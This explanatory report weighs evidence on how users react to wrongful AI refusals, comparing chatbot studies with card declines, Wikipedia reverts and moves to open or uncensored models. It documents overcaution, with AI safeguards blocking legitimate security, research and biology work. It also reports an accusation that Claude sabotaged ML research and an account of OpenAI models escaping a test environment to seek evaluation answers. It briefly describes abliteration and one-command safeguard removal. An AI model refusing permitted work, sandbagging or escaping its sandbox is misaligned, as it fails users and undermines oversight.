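The loss also doesn't simply rise with the number of refusals. In these samples, the original GPT-4 refused about 4% of opening prompts and had the largest loss per refusal, while the November 2023 version refused about 16% and had a smaller one. People may react more strongly to a refusal they don't expect, but the three GPT-4 versions also served different users at different times, and their intervals overlap.

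### Which refusals these figures cover

Kireyev did not separate rightful refusals from wrongful ones, so the losses in the table are averages over both. The cutoff of 0.01 is low enough to include the gangster speech and the hypnotised cousin, which many people would consider harmless, alongside real attempts to get dangerous help. A wrongful refusal could cause a larger loss than the average because the user resents it, or a smaller one because someone with an honest purpose is willing to explain and try again.

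The closest thing to a separate measurement of safety refusals comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people type a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a trained classifier to separate refusals on ethical or safety grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and safety refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, safety refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

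Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so the difference suggests that people also mind the reason for the refusal. The two kinds respond to different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But the difference remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, the length of each reply and how closely it followed the prompt.

Pasch then ran the prompts behind the 2,655 safety refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter did not flag 70% of them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of votes and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. People were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the filter had flagged the prompt, but they seldom preferred them in either case.

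The split is only a rough guide to false positives, because a filter misses some harmful prompts, and voters are usually judging refusals of their own requests and may think a justified refusal is wrong. Part of the gap may also reflect the rival model's behavior. It was probably more likely to refuse flagged prompts too, and a refusal can't lose badly to another refusal. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45%) than on unflagged ones (38%), which fits this explanation. If continued use follows the same pattern as votes, Kireyev's averages understate the effect of a false positive, though probably not by much.

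Neither study covers the strictest safeguards well. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev had too few similar answers to compare with the refusals. The estimated loss was 24.5 points, but the interval ran from 12.9 to 36.1 and the estimate failed the test for precision. The method works only where a safeguard is inconsistent, so it would have the same trouble with Fable 5's original block on biology. A classifier that screens prompts normally gives the same text the same score every time, which leaves no chance variation for the method to use.

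Both studies also used old models, from 2023 to 2025, and the refusals were outright. Neither study tested fallback, which ought to drive away fewer people because they still get an answer.

### Leaving a conversation and leaving for good

A user who sends no second message may have given up on the chatbot, or may have opened a new conversation and pasted in the same prompt. In the three largest WildChat samples, both prompts in 77% to 84% of Kireyev's matched pairs came from the same internet address, so the same people often sent nearly identical prompts more than once. One user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question about a Second World War game twice in a month, and dropped the conversation in which the model refused. Kireyev's measure counts that as a loss even if the user returned immediately.

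These repeat visitors did not create the effect. In the two GPT-4 Turbo samples, pairing only different users made the estimated losses larger, although the prompts in those pairs matched less closely. But the measure can overstate how many people stop using the chatbot, because someone who left a conversation may still have come back for another. It can also understate the reaction to a refusal, because it counts an angry retry as continued use.

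Kireyev warns against applying the percentages to consumer products because both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing models. These users had little to lose by leaving a free demo. A subscriber with months of saved conversations has more reason to put up with a refusal, and leaving would also mean canceling the subscription.

*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) followed people for longer. It examined three months of conversations in 2017 between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's Facebook Messenger chatbot, which answered general questions about exchange rates, credit cards and loans. The study looked at what people did when the chatbot misunderstood them or failed to understand at all, and counted a user as gone after more than ten days without a return. This cutoff was reasonable because 94.5% of users who had been away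 that long before the end of June did not come back during the rest of the period.

Users had a 14.9% chance of abandoning the chatbot after a first failure and a 25.9% chance after a second consecutive failure, even though the least patient users had presumably already left. Of those who left, 45% did so after a single failure and 90% after three or fewer in a row. First failures account for so many departures mainly because far more people experience one failure than two.

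Some failures were much more likely than others to drive people away. When people added an explanation to an earlier message, or finished a message they had sent too soon, and the chatbot replied that it didn't understand, more than half of them abandoned it. This finding rests on a few dozen cases, but it suggests that safeguards may drive users away by refusing them again after they have explained their purpose.

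These failures were misunderstandings, and they gave nobody reason to feel accused. The bank's customers could also use its website, its app or a branch. Li and colleagues did not report how many people stayed away for ten days after a conversation that went well, and the average user had only 1.7 sessions. Someone who wanted one exchange rate may have had no reason to return, so the 14.9% is an upper estimate of how many people a first failure drove away. The rise at the second failure is more informative, although people who hit two failures in a row may have been asking questions the chatbot could not answer.

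A brief search found no 2026 figures on how many people cancel or keep using AI chatbots after refusals. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated market shares using votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They found that strict moderation by the makers of proprietary models lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Those shares come from a model of how people choose between replies, not from counts of customers who switched.

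One anecdote comes from Grush (July 2026), a technology columnist who complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude increasingly read his requests as more nefarious than they were. He was already thinking of switching to Google's Gemini because it was better value, so a cancellation would have had at least two causes.

In November, Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Pietro Schirano had accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning research. Schirano, who once worked for Anthropic on contract according to his LinkedIn page, built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that sends Claude's work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. Schirano may have been wrong about the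 cause, but he still moved the work. If he still pays for Claude, Anthropic's cancellation figures would not include him.

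## Do people leave other services that flag them by mistake?

On Wikipedia, well-meaning newcomers are less likely to still be editing two months later if someone rejects their first edits. Many bank customers say they gave up a card after it was wrongly declined, but most figures on this come from the payments industry and its suppliers. Researchers have followed Wikipedia editors for weeks or months, whereas Kireyev's chatbot study followed users only to their next message.

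### How a bank declines a genuine purchase

When someone pays by card, a machine learning model gives the purchase a risk score. The bank combines the score with rules written by its experts, and analysts in a round-the-clock monitoring centre examine the alerts (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017, *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*). The model looks for breaks in a card's usual pattern, so a customer's own purchase can get a higher risk score if she makes it at a very unusual hour for her.

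Card fraud is about as rare as the harmful AI requests in the worked example near the start, which assumed 1 in 10,000. Wedge and colleagues had three years of records from the Spanish bank BBVA, with about 900 million transactions and 123,000 reports of fraudulent card use, or roughly one report per 7,350 transactions. They cite an industry estimate that only one in five transactions declared fraudulent is fraudulent. They also cite false positive rates of 10–15%. These can't be shares of all genuine purchases, because at BBVA's base rate a check that flagged 10% of genuine purchases would be right about once in 700 flags, not one in five. Their own model, which used more than 200 facts about each purchase and the card's past use, produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's system on 1.85 million test transactions.

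Estimates of how many customers have card purchases wrongly declined are rough. Javelin, a payments research firm, estimated that this happened to 15% of US cardholders in one year in the mid-2010s, on purchases worth almost $118 billion. ATM Marketplace, a trade news site, reported $264 billion for 2016. Wrongful declines probably didn't double that quickly, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on the method.

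Most people who have had a card declined can't be sure they were suspected of fraud. *Declined card transactions*, an analysis of online payments in Europe, found that 10% of domestic and 18% of cross-border payments failed. The causes included technical faults and ordinary business reasons as well as suspected fraud.

### What cardholders do next

In Javelin's survey, 39% of wrongly declined cardholders said they had abandoned the card. Taken literally, that means about 6% of all cardholders gave up a card each year for this reason. The survey relied on self-reports, and "abandoned" could mean anything from closing the account to paying with a different card for a while. Some of these cardholders may have been about to switch anyway.

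Other surveys asked people what they would do, which is weaker evidence still. ATM Marketplace reported that 42% of respondents said a false decline would motivate them to leave their bank. Among millennials, 59% said they were very or somewhat likely to leave, against 21% of seniors. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), based on 1,095 US consumers, found that people with higher incomes were more inclined to leave. In a 2023 survey cited in ClearSale's *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*, 42% said they would boycott an online store after a false decline. ClearSale sells fraud protection to online stores, so it benefits when they worry about false declines. Threatening to leave in a survey is also easier than changing banks, which means moving a salary and every regular payment.

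Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. The figure covers every kind of decline, including repeated declines for customers who have reached their credit limit and have little reason to try the card again, so it doesn't measure the effect of false accusations alone. It still fits the pattern in the Taiwanese bank's chatbot, where people were more likely to give up after a second failure than after a first.

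The customers who spend most also run into the most mistakes. According to *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders*, from FICO, another seller of fraud software, the top fifth of accounts by spending made up about 75% of the value of wrongly declined purchases. The same accounts made up 70% of all spending, so each dollar they spent was only slightly more likely to be wrongly declined. They had more false declines mainly because they used their cards more, and people who use a chatbot all day should run into more false flags for the same reason.

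### What happens to rejected Wikipedia editors

The evidence from Wikipedia is better because the site keeps a public record of every edit and every rejection. Anyone can edit an article, and anyone else can revert the edit, restoring the earlier version. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 that nobody had reverted, each by a different registered editor. They left out vandalism and cases where editors had undone their own work.

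Reverted editors were about 0.1 standard deviations less active in the week after the edit than in the week before, while the comparison group was about 0.3 standard deviations more active. Reverted editors also had roughly half the odds of still being active eight weeks later, after adjustment for experience and the size of the edit. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 60 out of 100 editors would otherwise have stayed, halving the odds leaves about 43.

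Among the editors who stayed, the share of edits that others reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from an underlying rate of 11%. These editors also changed fewer words at a time, so some of the improvement probably came from caution. But on average, reverted editors went on to add more lasting text per day than the comparison group, even counting those who quit. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl concluded that reverts do Wikipedia more good than harm. Their sample mixes deserved and undeserved reverts, though, and an editor presumably learns more from a deserved one.

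Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, came closer to isolating people who had done nothing malicious. They sampled 100 newcomers for each half-year from 2001 to 2011. They and a group of Wikipedia volunteers then read the edits from each newcomer's first session, without seeing the dates, and separated vandals and pranksters from people who were trying to help, even if their edits were poor.

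This separates innocent people from guilty ones, but not wrongful reverts from rightful ones. Many of the rejected edits did break a rule, and the readers had the impression that most rejections came from misunderstandings about Wikipedia's norms. An accusation of vandalism could still be false in these cases. For example, an editor using a tool called Twinkle can remove a newcomer's recent changes and send a prewritten message telling them not to vandalise the encyclopedia.

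Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The additional reverts can't explain the whole fall. If the additional 12% of newcomers who were reverted had all left, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, survival would have dropped by about 3 points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles, a separate form of rejection, may account for some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues also found that later newcomers were less likely to stay even after adjusting for rejection.

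In a statistical model of 1,708 good-faith newcomers, being reverted was associated with about 39% lower odds of staying. For someone with a 20% chance of staying, that would lower the chance to about 13%. When the reverter used a semi-automated tool, the estimated odds were a further 88% lower. This figure looks most relevant to AI safeguards, but it is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a further reduction of 3% to one of 99%, so the data are compatible with tools making almost no difference or driving nearly everyone away.

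Newcomers whose edits were reverted may also have been less able or less committed than the others, in ways the readers' categories missed. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes a replication on 769 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Reverted newcomers again stayed less often, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Wikipedia. These wikis declined in different years, which counts against explaining the decline by events such as the arrival of Facebook and smartphones. They had too few automated tools to test whether tools make rejection worse.

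### Distrust that newcomers don't notice

Some editions of Wikipedia treat all newcomers with suspicion, but this drives very few of them away. A system called FlaggedRevs hides edits by new and unregistered users from readers until a trusted editor approves them. Tran and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied its introduction on 17 editions, using data on nearly two million editors who made their first edit within 90 days of the change.

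Before FlaggedRevs, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared came back for another session within 60 days. The system lowered that rate by about 2%. But contributions from people without accounts, the editors least committed to the site, fell when the system arrived.

FlaggedRevs doesn't tell editors whether a reviewer has approved or rejected their work, which may be why so few took offence. If so, Wikipedia's newcomers react mainly to rejections they can see and take personally, and much less to a general policy of checking. The study can't confirm this, because all 17 editions used the same system. The median waiting time for users without accounts also differed widely, at two hours on the German edition and more than 13 days on the Russian one.

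### What a flag does to a borderline edit

Wikipedia's later tools resemble AI classifiers more closely. ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it is damaging, and edits above a set threshold get a coloured flag in the list that volunteers review. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compared edits that scored just below and just above a threshold on 23 language editions. Edits with such close scores are almost equally bad, so any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should come from the flag. The paper's estimates for the English edition are below.

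| Flag | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the lowest threshold, a flag roughly tripled the chance that someone would revert an edit of practically the same quality. The effect was larger for registered editors without a profile page, who are usually newcomers. The revert rate for their edits rose from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the rate for editors with a profile page rose from 4.0% to 7.4%.

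TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted a revert as controversial if a third editor later undid it, which is a rough sign of a mistake. At the two higher thresholds, flags slightly lowered the share of controversial reverts among unregistered editors, in one case from 3.08% to 2.81%, so reviewers were apparently not just following the flag. But this measure misses every wrongful revert that nobody noticed, and newcomers have few allies who might notice. The same problem affects an estimate that about 1% of a newer automatic tool's reverts would be false positives, which was posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikipedia's software.

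TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured what reviewers did, but didn't track whether flagged editors left. Their method could be used to study that too, and an AI developer could apply it to its own records. Users whose requests scored just above a classifier's threshold should resemble those whose requests scored just below it, so a difference in how many were still subscribers three months later would be good evidence of how many users leave because of a block. Unlike Kireyev's method, this one would work on classifiers.

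### Why newcomers react more than veterans

In the 2011 study, editors with more than a year's experience were as active as their unreverted peers within two weeks of a revert, while editors with less than a month's experience took more than four weeks to reach that level. If tenure entered the model in standard deviations, the published coefficients imply that a revert cut a brand-new editor's odds of staying by about 60%, and those of an editor with a year's experience by about 29%.

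A veteran editor can weigh one rejection against a long record of accepted edits. Reverts made up about 10% of all edits by 2010, so she has probably seen many of them and knows how to argue her case on an article's discussion page. A newcomer's rejected edit may be the only one he has ever made. He has less to lose by leaving, and he may not know whether he broke a rule or the reviewer was just impatient.

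Part of the difference arises because veterans are the people who didn't quit after earlier reverts, so their tolerance doesn't show that experience makes people more tolerant. AI companies that ask current subscribers how much refusals bother them face the same problem, because the people most bothered may already have left.

Who does the rejecting also matters. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl found that editors were less likely to stay when an experienced editor reverted them, and more likely to stay when an anonymous one did. People may find it easier to dismiss an outsider's opinion than a senior member's. Or experienced editors may be better at spotting people who would never have fitted in.

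Most newcomers leave Wikipedia whatever happens to them, so a gentler welcome could keep only a limited number of them. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews several attempts to keep newcomers, including a test of a homepage that suggested tasks to them, which involved 244,060 people on 27 editions. The homepage slightly increased the number who made a first edit, but not the number who stayed.

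Newcomers are the most likely to leave after a false positive, though heavy users encounter the most false positives. Some people are in effect members of both groups. A biologist who first tried Claude Fable 5 at its launch had no good experience with the model to weigh against a false positive, and her first professional question was almost certain to trigger the safeguard.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

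Having a second payment card is the closest match to having a second chatbot. Someone whose card is declined can pay with another and keep both accounts, and a chatbot user can paste a refused prompt into another chatbot just as quickly. Wikipedia editors have no rival encyclopedia of similar reach to take a rejected paragraph to. An editor who leaves gives up the activity altogether but, as an unpaid volunteer, loses no money. Wikipedia's figures on how many editors stay are therefore a poor forecast of how many users would cancel AI subscriptions. The card comparison suggests that users would more often keep the subscription and take some of their work to another company.

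Cardholders know their purchase was genuine but often don't know why it failed. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, it is usually impossible to tell whether the shop, the bank or a technical fault was responsible. Wikipedia's newcomers can read the accusation but may not know the rules well enough to judge whether it is fair. A chatbot user knows her own purpose and can usually see from a safety refusal that the subject was the problem. She therefore has more reason than a cardholder to feel accused, which is consistent with Pasch's finding that voters disliked safety refusals more than technical ones.

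The purpose of the check also matters. TJ Horan, who ran fraud products at FICO, argued in Experian's *Trust me* that customers forgive a declined payment more readily when they realise that the bank is protecting them. That is a vendor's opinion, but it is plausible, because the cardholder is the possible victim of the fraud. Users flagged by an AI safeguard can't take the same comfort, because they are the ones suspected of wrongdoing and the safeguard is there to protect other people from them.

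Other people rarely see a chatbot's refusal, whereas a cashier and a queue of shoppers may watch a card fail, and a Wikipedia revert stays in the article's public history under the editor's name. If embarrassment drives some people away, chatbots should lose fewer users per mistake than these services do. However, none of these studies separated embarrassment from the other effects of rejection, and people can feel insulted even when nobody else sees it. A product manager at the security company Entersekt told PYMNTS that shoppers feel almost personally insulted when a purchase is declined, though she was discussing purchases in general and had a product to sell. A chatbot's refusal also stops being private if an employer monitors the account, or if the safeguard escalates to a ban or a police report.

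Banks can correct a mistaken flag much more easily than AI companies can. A bank can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase, and it can rely on her answer if it can verify her identity. An AI company learns much less by asking a user whether she means harm, because someone planning an attack would also say no. It would have to check her profession or past conduct, which would probably take longer than the conversation.

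Wikipedia could correct a mistake as fast as a bank, because anyone can restore a reverted edit with a click, but in practice newcomers had to persuade the person who had rejected their edit. When they wrote on the article's discussion page, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors using Huggle, a tool for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. Newcomers also tried 2,250 times to start a discussion after a fully automatic program had reverted them, but none of the major programs could reply.

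## Do wrongly blocked people move to less safe tools?

Some wrongly blocked people do move to less safe tools, and the best-documented case comes from computer security. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating a break-in when the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked their requests. They finished the work with a Chinese model on their own machines. A few other teams have described similar switches, but their accounts don't show how common switching is, and companies that adopt Chinese models mostly do so for other reasons.

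### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security staff wanted to use a model to work out from the log what the agents had done, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

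The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so no provider could block the analysis. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. But the staff switched because of the block, since they had tried the hosted models first.

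The requests were harmless, so the blocks were false positives. Hugging Face didn't name the providers. If Anthropic was one of them, the block was a mistake under its own rules, which list incident response as a benign use it intends to allow.

Hugging Face has an interest in telling this story. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that the company's business is built around open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed US restrictions on them. Delangue told her that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or have their accounts flagged. The company's disclosure post is milder. It doesn't mention any flagged account, and it says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* gives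 the same sequence of events but took it from that post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A few days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their evaluation. According to Cisco's security research group, Talos, OpenAI had removed the safeguards for the test. The safeguards on commercial models therefore hindered the victim but did nothing to stop the attack.

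Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused. Here, switching to another model limited the damage from a false positive. When a government removes the alternatives, each wrongful block does more harm to the person blocked.

Few other organisations could have switched so easily. Cisco Talos notes that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, while most security teams lack the hardware and expertise to run one at short notice. Talos also says, without citing a source, that the switch delayed the response. This is compatible with Hugging Face's account, because the analysis could have been much faster than manual work but still finished later than if the first model had answered.

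### Other teams that switched

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, described a similar case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an AI agent whose code it had just published. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks but then refused to go further. Claude Code, running Fable 5, proposed handing the work to a less capable model. The team then completed the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

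Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But a model can't easily tell whose code it is, and OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request. Fable 5's block may also have been deliberate, since Anthropic's rules for low-risk dual use cover this kind of work.

Ng's team could have accepted the fallback to a weaker model, but it switched to other companies' models instead. A fallback can therefore also drive users away, although one team is weak evidence and Ng had reasons to switch that most users don't. He campaigns for open models, and the review gave him a chance to demonstrate his own product.

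He adds that several security officers have told him they are frustrated with refusals. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* likewise reports that guardrails are hindering network defenders and researchers who attack systems to find their weaknesses. These complaints don't show that anyone switched tools, because frustrated people may instead rephrase the request, do the work by hand or apply for trusted access.

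Cisco Talos recommends that security teams prepare for refusals in advance. In one suggested design, a gateway sends most work to a commercial model and automatically reroutes refused prompts to a smaller model that the team controls. With this setup, a company keeps its subscription and its staff may never notice a refusal. The provider sees the blocked request but not what happens to it afterwards.

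All of these accounts come from people with a technical or commercial stake in alternatives to the big closed models. They show that wrongful blocks can cause skilled users to switch, but not how often this happens.

### How many models come without safeguards?

Moving to an ordinary open-weight model doesn't always help. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of Kimi K3, refused harmless prompts even more often than Claude Opus 4.7. A protein designer blocked by Claude could instead try a more lenient model, such as Mistral Large 3, or look for a version of an open-weight model with the safeguards removed.

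One way to make these "uncensored" models is to retrain a model on examples that contain no refusals. Another, called abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern in a model's internal activity that produces refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by starting with a small set of known ones and tracing which other models derived from them or from the same training data. They checked 84 of the models at random, and all were uncensored.

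The models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The average is misleading because three versions of Mistral-7B and two of GPT-Neo account for about a third of all the downloads, while about 92% of the models on the list had no more than 10,000 each. The totals also don't establish a mass movement away from safeguards. Mistral-7B and GPT-Neo are general-purpose models, and Lin and colleagues say that the original Mistral-7B has no moderation built in. People may have downloaded it because it was small, free and good for its time. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, since one person or program can fetch the same model many times.

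Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models that developers advertised for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play. Another 1,390, or 12% of the total, were advertised for professional subjects that mainstream models often refuse, including unrestricted coding, medical advice and offensive cybersecurity. This second group is the best sign in the data that refusals push professionals towards uncensored models. But counts of what developers offered are only indirect evidence of demand, and some of the people who want an unrestricted hacking model are criminals whom a safeguard would have been right to block.

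10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Until late 2025, developers released about 89 originals a month. Then a free tool called Heretic made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

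The number of new applications built on these models began rising before Heretic existed. It grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to install and run models at home. Convenience could explain much of the growth, whether or not refusals by commercial models were becoming more annoying.

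10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve honest or harmful purposes. About 16% of all the applications process documents, a largely harmless use. But an AI model sorted the applications and no human checked the results, so the split is approximate. Neither count measures how many users had first been wrongly blocked elsewhere.

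### Why people choose open models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. Members ran local models because they wanted privacy, low running costs and a model that wouldn't change without warning. One used a local model in therapy because patient records had to stay private. Members also complained about "paternalistic" filters, and compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. They used uncensored versions for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play.

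The analysis doesn't include counts of how many members held each view, and the posts end in January 2025. Members found open models hard to install and generally less capable than commercial ones, and one calculated that a new computer would take six years of constant use to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. A wrongly blocked user without technical skills faces all of these obstacles and may decide that the refused question isn't worth the trouble.

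Switching to another commercial chatbot is much easier. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, mostly from online technology communities. Of the 170 who fully reported which tools they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months. These users can take a refused prompt to another chatbot without cancelling anything or opening a new account.

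In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 26 of 170 respondents (15.3%) named censorship as their biggest frustration, a category that included refusals of legitimate requests. Only invented facts were a more common complaint. Among the 26 users who rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, content policy was the most important reason for choosing it, averaging 3.69 out of 5. But only six respondents had switched to Grok from another main chatbot, and the researchers didn't ask whether a refusal had prompted them. These results fit the idea that strict safeguards send some people to more permissive competitors, but the numbers are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

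Companies' reasons are better documented and mainly commercial. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models. An April letter from the Homeland Security Committee to Airbnb quotes the company as saying it relied on the Chinese model Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". A letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), also mentions competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization.

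The companies' tasks support this explanation. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Safeguards rarely interrupt this work, apart from some coding. Customization could include loosening a model's restrictions, so refusals may still be part of the reason. But the spread of Chinese models isn't good evidence that American safeguards are too strict unless there is reason to think price alone doesn't explain it.

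Developers also tend to stay with a provider that has let them down in other ways. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had to replace a model that its provider was withdrawing. In the 2,236 cases where developers named the new model, they moved to a different provider 8% of the time. In another 16%, they kept the old provider and added a second one. The share that switched was 7% whether or not the withdrawal had broken the application.

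These developers hadn't been accused of anything, and their old provider usually offered an obvious successor. A user whose whole field is blocked has no such successor and so has a stronger reason to leave. But twice as many developers added a provider as switched providers, which would fit with blocked users keeping their main chatbot and using another for the requests it refuses.

### What people did when websites blocked them

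Nobody has followed wrongly blocked chatbot users from one service to another, but researchers have done this with users blocked from pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Two big competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to measure how searches changed after states passed age verification laws. They combined data from states without these laws to estimate what searches would have been if the laws hadn't passed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than this estimate. Searches for a major site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services,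 which can make a user appear to be in another state, were 23.6% higher. The first two figures don't cancel out, because a 48% rise for a smaller site can be far fewer people than a 51% fall for a larger one. The search data also don't show how many people went on to use a VPN.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the time people spent on websites, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. Because the panel stores each device's home location, it still captured visits through a VPN. The last column below is a simple calculation from their figures.

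| What happened to the time | Of every 100 hours before the blocks | Share of the 50 affected hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never blocked anyone | 50 | Not affected |
| Continued on blocked sites through a VPN | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that didn't comply | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

People kept up about 80% of the activity that the blocks were supposed to prevent. Getting round the block accounted for three times as many hours as moving to a competitor. Brown and colleagues also found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. People who did move went to big, familiar sites without age checks.

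Pornhub blocked whole states without judging any individual, so these users weren't falsely accused and had no reason to take the block personally. However, everyone in the panel was an adult, and the laws were meant to keep out minors. Much like the biologists whom Fable 5 turned away at its launch, the panel members were harmless people caught by a block aimed at others. If blocked chatbot users behaved the same way, few would give up, and more would find a way past the safeguard than would switch to another tool.

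The proportions may well differ for AI. A VPN fully restores access to a blocked site in a few clicks, but rewording a prompt may not work. Competing pornography sites also offer nearly the same product, while a biologist or programmer may find the next-best model noticeably worse. The panel missed visits in private browsing windows, so even the figures for pornography may not apply to people outside the panel.

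Removing content can have a similar effect to blocking visitors. Brown and colleagues describe earlier research on Pornhub's deletion of every video from unverified uploaders, which led some of its audience to move to competing sites. Those viewers had lost content they wanted but hadn't been accused of anything.

The only claim about where people go after AI services ban them comes from Cisco Talos, which cites no evidence. It writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to models they ran themselves after AI companies banned them. Even if that is true, the companies had good reason to ban these hackers. Determined attackers also have more to gain from switching than honest users whose questions are occasionally refused, so the hackers' behavior is a poor guide to what those users would do.

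### What a developer loses when a blocked user moves

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for patterns across conversations, warn a user, suspend an account or report a threat. It loses these options when the user moves to a downloaded model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use and modify open-weight models without oversight by the original developer. If the user was wrongly blocked, the developer is also less likely to discover its mistake, because someone who has solved the problem elsewhere has little reason to appeal.

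Even a correct block prevents only the harm that a criminal can't do with the next-best tool. Blocking the vulnerability searches that led to the June export controls would barely have hindered a criminal, since weaker models could do them too. A block would hinder him much more in areas where the newest closed model is far ahead, though perhaps not for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and said the gap was shrinking.

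Such blocks still have some use, because a delay of some months gives defenders time to repair their systems, and some would-be attackers will give up when they lose the easy option. But less skilled attackers can get help. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on three underground forums teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial hacking chatbots, with ready-made scripts.

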